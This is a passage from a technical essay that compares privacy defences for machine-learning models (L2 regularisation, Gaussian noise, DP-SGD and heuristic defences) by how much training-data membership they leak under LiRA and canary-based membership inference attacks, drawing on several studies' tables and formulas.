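| Data-free distillation | 92.4% | 1.3% | 72.2% |

Data-free distillation looked the safest of the five on ordinary images and was the second worst on canaries.

Part of the difference comes from fitting the attack to the defence. HAMP's probabilities are random, so Aerni and colleagues ignored them. They queried the model with 18 shifted and flipped copies of each image and trained a small classifier on which copies the model classified correctly. Even on ordinary images, this nearly tripled the TPR.

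The canaries must also suit the defence. Mislabelled canaries don't expose leakage in a network trained without labels, so one evaluation of self-supervised learning planted images from a different dataset, ImageNet, and directly attacked the part of the network trained without labels.

SELENA has a proof that its group of models reveals nothing about a record if the attacker queries only that record. The proof doesn't cover the case where a similar record passes a mislabelled record's label on to the final model. SELENA's designers thought such pairs unlikely, but Aerni and colleagues found some in CIFAR-10. Mislabelled canaries alone gave a TPR of 13.8%. Adding near-copies of them as further random members raised it to 52.7%, and putting a copy in every model's training data raised it to 99.7%.

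SELENA is also an example of a defence that was vulnerable to a later attack, in which another team exploited a weakness that SELENA's designers had considered and dismissed. Aerni and colleagues don't claim that their attacks are the best possible, and say that finding the strongest canaries for a given defence is still an open problem.

Security often relies on methods without a proof. Nobody has proved that the AES cipher is secure, yet banks and governments use it because provable alternatives need much more computation. The comparison with AES is fair up to a point, but cryptographers have spent decades designing attacks specifically against AES, and nobody has done this for a model owner's choice of L2 penalty, such as λ = 0.003.

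### What follows for λ and σ

Aerni and colleagues did not test a plain L2 penalty or plain Gaussian noise as a defence. But they trained their "undefended" model with weight decay of 0.0005 and with flipped and shifted images, and the attack still identified every canary at an FPR of 0.1%. The weight decay that most people use therefore did not protect the most exposed records.

This result doesn't show what a penalty 10 or 20 times stronger would do. RelaxLoss is the closest of the five to a strong penalty, since it also limits how well the model fits its training data, and its canary TPR was 74%. But unlike a penalty, RelaxLoss controls the average loss of a batch, which can be high even when the model fits one odd record closely. Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that a very strong L2 penalty protected 50 outlier images but made the model underfit.

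HAMP is the defence most similar to output noise, and like MemGuard it leaves the predicted labels exposed. Gaussian noise large enough to change some of those labels would protect better against a label-only attack than HAMP does, but the changed labels would reduce accuracy.

Brännvall, Adomaitis and colleagues (2024) tested gradient noise more directly in *Technical Report for the Forgotten-by-Design Project*. They trained ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise but no clipping, and attacked them with LiRA, using more than 300 shadow models for each setting. They also tried giving less weight to the images that were most exposed in an earlier attack. They report the logarithm of TPR divided by FPR, which is converted back in the table.

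| Training | Test accuracy | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 70.0% | 18.4% |
| Noise, σ = 0.01 | 69.7% | 4.2% |
| Noise, σ = 0.03 | 65.6% | 0.14% |
| Noise, σ = 0.01, and less weight on exposed images | 70.5% | 0.55% |

Noise of 0.01 removed three quarters of the confident identifications with almost no loss of accuracy. This is the best result for plain Gaussian noise against a strong attack. However, the starting model was only 70% accurate, while the same type of network can exceed 93% on this task. The same noise might reduce a better model's accuracy much more.

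The 0.55% in the last row is again an average. Brännvall and colleagues also score each image by the distance between its "in" and "out" averages, divided by the square root of the sum of the two variances. The highest score fell from nearly 7 to slightly above 2 in that setting. If both curves are normal with equal spread, a score of 2 gives a TPR of about 40% at an FPR of 0.1%. So the attack would still identify the most exposed image roughly 70 times as often as the average one.

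### Why rare records stay exposed

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, offers a reason why this pattern is so stubborn. He says that an algorithm memorises a record's label if a model trained with the record predicts that label and a model trained without it probably wouldn't. As a formula, the amount of memorisation for a record (x, y) is

$$\text{mem}(x,y) = \Pr[\text{model says } y \mid \text{record in}] - \Pr[\text{model says } y \mid \text{record out}]$$

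For the crude attacker from the overfitting theorem, the first term is the true positive rate on this record and the second is the false positive rate. Memorisation therefore equals that attacker's advantage on the record.

Averaged over the training set, the first term is the training accuracy and the second is very nearly the test accuracy, so the average memorisation is about equal to the generalisation gap. A model trained on 25,000 images with a gap of 4 points has memorised the equivalent of about 1,000 labels, but the gap doesn't show which images they belong to.

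Feldman argues that a good model may have to memorise some of its training data. Many data sets have a long tail of rare kinds of record. If the training data contain a single aeroplane without wings, the learning algorithm can't determine whether it is a fluke or an example of a rare kind that will appear again. Suppose that one new image in 20 belongs to a kind that appears only once in the training data, and that the model can classify it only by copying that one example's label. If copying works 90% of the time and guessing works 10% of the time, a model that doesn't memorise these examples loses four percentage points of accuracy.

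This also explains part of the downside of a proof, because a limit on the attacker's advantage also limits how far the model can memorise any label. If we know only that training satisfies ε = 1 with a tiny δ, that limit is about 0.46. If training also follows the Gaussian curve with μ = 0.27, the limit is 0.11.

The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) warns that it is unclear how far the theory applies to typical data sets. Memorising a wrong label does not help a model, so an algorithm that could identify mislabelled records could in principle protect some of the most exposed records without making the model worse. However, *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of rare features.

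Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting*, looked for exposed records in models that generalise well. On average, an L2 penalty worked well. On the shopping data, λ = 0.001 cut the attacker's advantage from 13.9% to 4.9% and raised test accuracy from 87.5% to 88.4%. On CIFAR-10, λ = 0.0005 raised accuracy from 87.9% to 91.5% but cut the advantage only from 22.1% to 19.1%. Raising λ to 0.005 cut the advantage to under 1% but lowered accuracy to 60%.

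Their best CIFAR-10 model, which combined λ = 0.0005 with dropout, reached 91.8% accuracy, but the advantage was still 15.4%. They then took the training images that a loss threshold identified at an FPR of 1% and plotted the network's internal representation of them. Most lay at the edges of their class's cluster. Heat maps of the pixels behind each decision showed that the network relied on incidental details, such as a red net in front of a cat or the people riding on a truck.

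The finding agrees with the list of exposed images from the 20,000 models, but it's weaker evidence than it looks. The model got 99.85% of its training images right, eight points more than its test images, so "not overfitted" is a generous description. A loss threshold is also a poor way to identify exposed members, as Carlini and colleagues showed, and Khalil and colleagues acknowledge that they should have measured TPR at low FPR.

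One paper proposes protecting outliers by blending each image's logits with those of a typical image of the predicted class. On the paper's best model, this halved the attacker's advantage from 15.4% to 7.7% without changing accuracy. The gap between training and test accuracy is 8.1 points, so an attacker who only checks whether the predicted label is correct would do better than 7.7%. The blending seems to have removed all the leakage except what the labels reveal, and the paper's attacks couldn't show what remained.

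### The case that attacks look stronger than they are

Defenders of λ have a good reply to all of this. Researchers often attack models that nobody would deploy, and give the attacker knowledge that real attackers lack. Jebreel and Sánchez tested LiRA without these advantages, using 256 shadow models on four data sets. They changed four things:

- **Training.** They added stronger image augmentation, dropout and more weight decay. In some runs they also started from a network pretrained on ImageNet.
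- **Thresholds.** The attacker sets the threshold using only shadow models, not the target's own scores on labelled data.
- **Prior odds.** Members make up 1% or 10% of the people the attacker considers, not half.
- **Repetition.** They repeated the whole experiment 12 times to see whether LiRA flags the same images.

The table shows the effect of better training alone. The loss ratio is test loss divided by training loss. The last column gives the best result of any LiRA version, since an attacker can choose which version to use.

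| Data | Training | Test accuracy | Loss ratio | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Baseline | 93.6% | 71.0 | 10.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Regularised | 94.1% | 1.9 | 3.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Regularised, pretrained | 97.0% | 1.4 | 0.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Baseline | 69.3% | 10.2 | 15.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Regularised | 68.2% | 1.5 | 3.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Regularised, pretrained | 83.6% | 1.8 | 2.4% |
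| Shopping | Baseline | 94.9% | 1.7 | 4.5% |
| Shopping | Regularised | 93.2% | 1.2 | 0.8% |

On a traffic-sign dataset, even the baseline's TPR was only 0.3%. Across 41 configurations, a higher loss ratio was associated with a more successful attack, and models with a ratio below 2 were much less vulnerable. Jebreel and Sánchez suggest using the ratio as a warning sign because it takes little computation and doesn't require running an attack.

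They also varied weight decay alone on CIFAR-10, which gives λ its first proper sweep against LiRA:

| λ | Test accuracy | Loss ratio | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 92.6% | 17.6 | 4.8% |
| 0.0005 | 93.8% | 26.1 | 5.9% |
| 0.005 | 92.2% | 2.1 | 1.4% |
| 0.01 | 89.3% | 1.4 | 0.5% |
| 0.05 | 18.9% | 1.0 | 0.1% |

The usual L2 penalty of 0.0005 gave the best accuracy and the highest leakage. Multiplying it by ten removed three quarters of the confident identifications and lowered accuracy by 1.6 points. This strongly supports the L2 penalty as a defence, at least for the average record.

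Accusations are less reliable when members are a small share of the people tested. If 1,000 of 100,000 people are members, an attack with a TPR of 3.5% and an FPR of 0.1% correctly accuses 35 members and wrongly accuses 99 non-members, so only 26% of its accusations are right. Jebreel and Sánchez measured almost the same figure on the regularised CIFAR-10 models. They say that this doubt gives people "plausible deniability" but not safety, since someone may still use a list that is 26% right to decide whom to investigate.

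The same calculation gives a different answer for the most exposed person. With a TPR of 99.9% at an FPR of 0.1%, an attacker who starts with odds of 1% will be right in 91% of accusations. Low starting odds therefore protect people with typical exposure much better than the most exposed.

The attacker also did worse when setting thresholds without access to the target. Jebreel and Sánchez aimed for an FPR of 0.001%, but standard LiRA averaged 0.033% against regularised CIFAR-10 models. A version of LiRA that estimates one spread for all images mostly avoided this problem, with an FPR of 0.002%. When members made up 10% of the population, about 97% of the images it labelled as members were members.

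At an FPR of 0.001%, LiRA flagged 4,833 different images across the 12 runs, but only 367 in every run. *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (2025) had already reported similar disagreement for six attacks. The ranking of images by exposure was more consistent, with a correlation of about 0.83 between runs, so Jebreel and Sánchez recommend using LiRA to rank records rather than to identify a fixed set of vulnerable ones.

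This instability is a weak argument for privacy. An owner publishes one model, and a person whose record leaks from it is no better off because a different random seed would have exposed someone else. Jebreel and Sánchez accept this point. Their results also include some strong identifications. For each of 401 images, in at least one of the 12 runs, LiRA correctly identified the image as a member in at least half of the 128 models trained on it and never wrongly did so in the 128 others.

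Every rate in the study is an average over the data set, and the study used no canaries, but label memorisation gives a hint of what they might reveal. On CIFAR-10, regularisation cut LiRA's TPR by two thirds but only shrank the generalisation gap from 6.3 to 4.7 points. With about 25,000 training images per model, the remaining gap is still equivalent to 1,170 memorised labels, down from about 1,580. The improvement seems to come more from less extreme confidence than from forgetting odd records. Pretraining cut the gap more, to 1.7 points.

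Jebreel and Sánchez recommend that owners regularise their models and use pretraining where they can, and that evaluators report the loss ratio, use realistic thresholds and odds, and repeat their runs. They also warn that scarce or unbalanced data, or an attacker with access to the model's internals, could bring the leak back. This advice is sensible, but the loss ratio is an average, so it can hide leaks that affect only a few records. RelaxLoss is designed to keep the training loss from falling too low, so its ratio was probably low, yet the attack still identified 74% of its canaries.

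### A test for an owner who relies on λ or σ

A model's owner wants to know how exposed the person most at risk is in a model trained with the owner's particular λ or σ. Neither side's experiments show this, but a few hours of computing can give a useful answer.

1. **Choose canaries that suit the defence.** About 500 records with random wrong labels are a good start for a classifier, and they also suit input noise, which leaves the labels unchanged. With an L2 penalty on numerical data, add records with unusually large values, because the penalty barely touched the outlier in the ridge regression example.
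2. **Train 64 models with the exact settings.** Each canary goes into a random half of them, and all other records go into every model. At the seven minutes that Jebreel and Sánchez needed per ResNet-18, this takes about seven and a half hours.
3. **Check the labels.** Count how often the models return a canary's planted label when they trained on it, and how often when they didn't. The difference is the average memorisation of the canaries, and the attacker's advantage can't be lower if outsiders see the model's true labels.
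4. **Attack with the defence in place.** Run LiRA on each model with the other 63 as shadow models, using both separate and shared estimates of the spread. Then run a label-only attack with altered copies, and keep the best result. If the noise is on the outputs, apply it to the shadow models too, and let the attacker average repeated queries.
5. **Report the TPR at an FPR of 0.1%, beside test accuracy, for every λ or σ tried.** After choosing a setting, repeat the test with fresh canaries, since the winning setting may have been lucky with the old ones.

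A high true positive rate at a low false positive rate conclusively rules out a strong differential privacy guarantee. If the attack identifies half the canaries at an FPR of 0.1%, the true positive rate is 500 times the false positive rate, so the training program can't satisfy any guarantee with ε much below 6.2 and a tiny δ. A low result shows only that these attacks failed on these canaries, though this is still far better evidence of privacy than a low average attack success rate. The owner should also run the same test on a model trained with gradient clipping and noise and tuned to the same accuracy, because L2 regularisation or unclipped Gaussian noise is only worth choosing if it protects at least as well.

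## Whether clipped noise with a meaningless budget beats both

An owner who would lose too much accuracy under a meaningful privacy guarantee can still use DP-SGD, clipping each record's gradient as usual but adding so little noise that ε reaches the thousands or millions. The guarantee is then vacuous, so the method has to be judged as a heuristic defence, like L2 regularisation and unclipped noise, by how much the model leaks at a given accuracy.

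Aerni and colleagues argue that researchers rarely make this comparison fairly. People who propose a heuristic defence usually compare it with DP-SGD at an ε of about 4 to 8, which has low accuracy on CIFAR-10. None of the original evaluations of the five defences that Aerni and colleagues studied included a DP-SGD model with more than 80% accuracy. The untuned DP-Adam model of Chandrinos and colleagues was an even weaker baseline, with 59.7% accuracy.

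### DP-SGD tuned for accuracy

Aerni and colleagues tuned DP-SGD on CIFAR-10 for three levels of accuracy and ran the same canary test on each model as on the five heuristic defences. All three runs clip gradients to length 1. The last two columns give LiRA's TPR at an FPR of 0.1%.

| Test accuracy | ε | Noise multiplier | Batch size | Passes through the data | Ordinary images | Canaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
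| 88.3% | about 3,560 | 0.2 | 2,048 | 200 | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| 91.1% | about 180 million | 0.00625 | 64 | 16 | 2.2% | 9.5% |
| 91.9% | about 1.1 billion | 0.003125 | 64 | 25 | 4.8% | 63.2% |

The most private heuristic defence, HAMP, had the same accuracy as the 88.3% model and leaked ten times as much, with a canary TPR of 28.5%. SELENA and data-free distillation were one or two points more accurate than the 91.1% model and leaked at least 5.5 times as much.

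An evaluation on ordinary images would have missed most of this, because the 91.1% DP-SGD model and RelaxLoss both scored 2.2% on them. But RelaxLoss's canaries were 34 times as exposed as its ordinary images, compared with only four times for the DP-SGD model.

Several techniques made these baselines stronger than the usual ones. The network used group normalisation instead of batch normalisation. Each image contributed eight altered copies per step, and the program averaged their gradients before clipping, so the extra copies didn't increase the image's influence. The published weights were a running average over training, which smooths out some of the noise.

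Between the 88.3% model and the 91.1% model, Aerni and colleagues cut both the batch size and the noise multiplier by a factor of 32. The noise in each averaged gradient therefore stayed the same size, but each record made up 1/64 of a batch instead of 1/2,048. This is why ε rose from thousands to hundreds of millions, while the measured leak rose only from 2.7% to 9.5%.

DP-SGD loses its advantage just above 91% accuracy. The most accurate DP-SGD model had a canary TPR of 63.2%, while SELENA was more accurate and had a lower TPR of 52.7%. Both rates are too high for sensitive data. Aerni and colleagues suspect that no defence can protect the most exposed records at this accuracy without public data, which is consistent with Feldman's argument about rare examples.

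Their experiment doesn't show whether clipped noise beats L2 regularisation or plain Gaussian noise, because it includes neither a strong L2 penalty nor plain noise. In Jebreel and Sánchez's sweep, a weight decay of 0.005 gave 92.2% accuracy and a TPR of 1.4% on ordinary images. That looks at least as good as the DP-SGD model with 91.1% accuracy, though the networks and training sets differ. RelaxLoss also looked as good as DP-SGD on ordinary images, and neither team tested a weight decay of 0.005 on canaries.

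Two smaller reservations are that the study covers one data set, and that the attacks on the self-supervised models used direct access to part of the network while the attack on DP-SGD used only the final model's outputs. Aerni and colleagues knew of no attack on a finished DP-SGD model that beats LiRA.

### Is it the clipping or the noise?

The noise in the 91.1% model is tiny compared with one record's gradient. After clipping, a gradient can have length 1, while the noise in that direction has a standard deviation of 0.00625, so the gradient can stand out by 160 standard deviations. An attacker who saw every update would easily find the record. These figures might suggest that clipping provides all the protection, but they don't prove it.

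However, the noise goes into all of the network's roughly 2.7 million weights, so the whole noise vector has a norm of about 10, compared with at most 64 for the sum of a batch's clipped gradients. Noise of that size could still act as a regulariser, as it does without clipping.

Brännvall (2026), in *Exponential-Family Membership Inference*, measured what the noise adds. He trained models on four data sets at four noise multipliers, clipping every gradient to length 10, then ran LiRA and three related attacks with 64 shadow models. Each cell gives test accuracy, then the best attack's TPR at 1% FPR. An attack no better than chance would score 1%.

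| Noise multiplier | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Location | Shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.1%, 15.6% | 40.0%, 9.3% | 66.4%, 15.3% | 89.6%, 2.1% |
| 0.01 | 71.6%, 4.9% | 27.7%, 2.8% | 64.6%, 8.4% | 87.3%, 1.7% |
| 0.1 | 71.2%, 3.8% | 26.4%, 2.4% | 55.8%, 3.6% | 86.4%, 1.6% |
| 1 | 54.1%, 1.3% | 9.0%, 1.2% | 7.1%, 1.5% | 77.3%, 1.2% |

Only the noise level in the last row gives a meaningful guarantee, with ε between 5.7 and 8.9, and it ruins two of the four models. But on CIFAR-10, a noise multiplier of 0.01, with ε above a million, removed two thirds of the attack's hits and lowered accuracy by 4.5 points. On CIFAR-100, the same noise lowered accuracy by 12 points, from 40%. Another tenfold increase in noise changed little on either dataset.

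The first row is a run with clipping and no noise, and it still leaked a lot. But its clipping bound of 10 is loose, ten times the one Aerni and colleagues used, so it may have shortened few gradients. The sweep has no unclipped run to compare it with. Brännvall's main experiments use unclipped models, but with different normalisation and training settings, so we can't attribute the difference in results to clipping.

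The 2024 experiment by Brännvall, Adomaitis and colleagues had the opposite gap because it added noise without clipping. A little noise again removed most of LiRA's hits, so small amounts of noise protected the average record well with or without clipping. Neither experiment used canaries to test the most exposed records, where clipping ought to matter.

The sweep also shows that LiRA isn't always the strongest attack on a noisy model. LiRA estimates four numbers for each record, which it can't do well when noise hides most of the signal. A simpler attack that estimates only one number per record, equivalent to RMIA, did best on all four data sets at a noise multiplier of 1. At a multiplier of 0.01 the attacks performed similarly on CIFAR-10, so Aerni and colleagues' reliance on LiRA probably didn't make DP-SGD look much safer than it is.

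### What clipping does to one odd record

The earlier ridge regression example shows the difference between a penalty and a clipping bound. Adding one outlier at x = 100 to 999 ordinary training records at x = 1 cut the model's error on the outlier from 10 to 0.91.

Now clip every gradient to length 1, and suppose that the 999 ordinary records lie exactly on a line. With half the squared error as the loss, the outlier's gradient starts at 100 × 10 = 1,000, and clipping shrinks it to 1. As the slope moves away from the line by some amount s, each ordinary record pulls back with a force of s. The two sides balance when

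$$999\,s = 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad s \approx 0.001$$

The model's prediction for the outlier then moves by only 0.1, so the error on that record is 9.9 instead of 0.91. The slope that the other records determine barely changes. An L2 penalty strong enough to leave an error of 9 would cut that slope by 89%, because it shrinks what the model learned from every record.

Adding noise without clipping has the same problem. The outlier moves the slope by 0.09 without clipping and by 0.001 with it, so hiding the outlier takes about 90 times as much noise without clipping. With clipping, no single record, however extreme, can move the slope by more than about 0.001.

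This works so well because 999 records counteract the outlier. A network with millions of weights has directions in which few other records counteract a given record, so its clipped contributions can add up over many steps. The learning rate, batch size and number of passes limit the total. All three DP-SGD runs used a learning rate of 4. If that rate stayed constant, a record's direct contributions could move the weights of the 88.3% model by at most 4/2,048 per pass, or 0.39 over 200 passes. The limit on the total is 1.0 for the 91.1% model and 1.6 for the 91.9% model.

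The canary TPRs rise in the same order, at 2.7%, 9.5% and 63.2%. The comparison is rough because it leaves out how one push changes later gradients, and the last run also had half the noise of the one before. But it may explain why a few more passes at a small batch size could undo so much of the protection.

Clipping each record also does little for a person who supplies thousands of records. In *Privacy Risks in Time Series Forecasting*, Johansson, Olsson and colleagues (2025) attacked models that predict the next stretch of a brain recording or a household's electricity use. Each person's data was split into 14,881 overlapping windows, each a separate training record. On the brain recordings, nearly every version of LiRA they tried on one type of model identified everyone in the training data with no false positives, even though training had stopped early to prevent overfitting. With record-level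 clipping, each person would still contribute 14,881 clipped gradients per pass over the data, unless the owner treated all their records as one, as with a patient's hospital stays.

### Noise chosen from a cap on attack accuracy

In tests, clipped noise with ε in the millions leaks far less than its guarantee allows. One response is to prove a guarantee that addresses membership inference more directly than an (ε, δ) pair does.

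Ertan and van Dijk keep differential privacy's powerful attacker but turn their limit on attack accuracy around. The owner picks the largest advantage a that any attacker may have, and a formula gives the noise multiplier for training with M steps per pass and E passes:

$$\sigma = \left[\ln\!\left(1 + M\left((1+4a^2)^{1/E} - 1\right)\right)\right]^{-1/2}$$

This form holds for a up to one half. For a = 0.1, 100 steps per pass and 10 passes, it gives σ = 1.74, and no attacker can then be right more than 55% of the time. The formula takes about a microsecond to evaluate, whereas searching with a numerical accountant took minutes or hours in the paper's tests. In the paper's training runs, the formula gave 15% to 25% more noise than necessary. A calculation that takes about ten seconds finds the exact minimum noise, and using it raised model accuracy by 0.4 to 2.4 points.

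A cap on attack accuracy is easier to understand than ε, but meeting it reduces the model's accuracy just as much. With the cap at 55%, an image classifier trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 reached only about 40% accuracy, while a language model already trained on public text kept about 87% on SST-2. The exact noise levels correspond to an ε of about 1 at δ = 0.00001, which is a strong guarantee.

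The cap on advantage is also weak on its own at low false positive rates, where accusations are most confident. An advantage of at most 0.1 allows a TPR of 10.1% at an FPR of 0.1%. The same noise gives an ε of about 1, which limits the TPR at that FPR to about 0.3%. Ertan and van Dijk acknowledge that they have no exact formula for the full trade-off curve, so an owner who worries about confident accusations should also calculate ε.

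### An attacker who cannot see the other records

A second response is to assume a weaker attacker. *Gaussian Membership Inference Privacy* (Leemann, Pawelczyk and Kasneci, 2023) starts from Carlini and colleagues' observation that models with ε above 5,000, or with no guarantee, still resist membership inference to some extent. It suggests that differential privacy protects against more than necessary, including attackers who fill the training set with their own records.

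The attacker knows the model's weights and design but can't see or alter the training data. The target record comes at random from the same population as the other records. The guarantee limits this weaker attacker using the Gaussian curve from differential privacy, with parameter μ. Any algorithm that satisfies the differential privacy version for some μ also satisfies this one, so the owner never needs more noise than differential privacy requires at the same μ.

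Training often needs no added noise when the attacker doesn't know the other records in a batch, because those records obscure the target's gradient just as added noise would. Leemann and colleagues fine-tuned only the last 650 weights of an image classifier on CIFAR-10, and calculated that ordinary training satisfied their definition of membership inference privacy for any μ above 0.86. A μ of 0.86 limits the attacker's TPR to about 1.3% at an FPR of 0.1%. At most values of μ, models trained to meet their definition were considerably more accurate than models with the differential privacy guarantee for the same μ.

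However, the definition averages over target records, so it has the same problem as ordinary attack tests. Aerni and colleagues' "name and shame" defence, which publishes whether one particular person is in the data, would easily satisfy it because a random target is almost never that person.

The formula for a single training step makes the gap visible. For a large batch of n records it comes to roughly

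$$\mu \approx \sqrt{K/n}$$

where K measures how unusual the target's gradient is compared with the population's. For a typical record, K is about the number of trained weights d. With d = 650 and n = 6,500, a typical record has a μ of 0.32 and a TPR of at most 0.3% at an FPR of 0.1%. A record whose gradient is ten times as unusual in length has a K 100 times as large, so its μ is 3.2 and its TPR can reach 53%. The theoretical curves that Leemann and colleagues check against attacks assume K = d. The owner can limit K by clipping, but they would have to choose a limit that covers the odd records, and then the guarantee for typical records gets worse.

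The result is also an approximation for large batches, so it's not a proof in the same sense as DP-SGD's. When Leemann and colleagues audited it, attacks on five training steps did barely better than attacks on one, although the theory assumes that each step reveals fresh information. Their limit may therefore overstate the risk to typical records over a whole training run.

PAC privacy, which Hanshen Xiao and Srinivas Devadas proposed in 2023, also assumes that the data come at random from a known source. The owner runs the whole computation many times on different random samples, measures how much the output varies, and adds Gaussian noise scaled to that variation. This avoids having to work out the sensitivity, which was the obstacle to adding noise to a neural network's finished weights. The guarantee caps the information that the output gives about the data, which limits how much the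 output can improve any attacker's odds. With a cap of 0.01 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), an attacker who would be right half the time without the output can be right at most 57% of the time with it. A model whose weights change a lot from one sample to the next needs a lot of noise, and the guarantee doesn't cover a record unlike anything in the assumed source.

### Noise built into the network

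Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Neural Networks with Privacy Using Neural Stochastic Differential Equations*, claim the full guarantee of differential privacy against the attacker it usually assumes, without clipping gradients. Their networks treat the layers as small steps in solving a differential equation and add fresh Gaussian noise to the activations at every step.

The proof limits how fast the noise-free part of the network can stretch the difference between two inputs. If that rate is at most L over a total time T, then two inputs at most 1 apart give outputs at most TL apart. TL therefore bounds the sensitivity, so the Gaussian mechanism applies, and the privacy loss adds up over the training steps.

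Two of its assumptions are hard to accept. It compares only inputs at most 1 apart, but nothing in it ensures that two people's records are that close. It also assumes that the gradients depend on the private data only through the noisy final output. In ordinary training they also depend on the exact records and labels. Noise on the activations had the same problem, and the equations don't remove it.

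The design worked well as a heuristic defence. On CIFAR-10, Hong and colleagues measured LiRA's TPR at an FPR of 0.1%. It was 4.0% against an ordinary network, which had 86.0% accuracy, and 0.14% against theirs, which had 81.9%. A network trained with DP-SGD at ε = 8 had similar protection but was 7.5 points less accurate than theirs.

Most of the gain came without noise. With the noise switched off, the same design had 83.9% accuracy, a TPR of 0.4% and a generalisation gap of 5.2 points, compared with a gap of 12.2 points for the ordinary network. Adding noise removed the rest of the gap. So the result mainly supports the view that reducing overfitting makes membership harder to detect.

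The comparison also used weak baselines. The L2 penalty, which left a TPR of 2.4%, had a λ of 0.00001, a fiftieth of the common 0.0005 and far below the strengths that had worked elsewhere. DP-SGD at ε = 8 had to meet a guarantee that Hong and colleagues' own network may not meet, because the proof covers only ε below 1 and aiming for ε = 1 destroyed the network's accuracy. A fairer comparison would lower DP-SGD's noise until it also reached 82% accuracy, and would include canaries in the attack.
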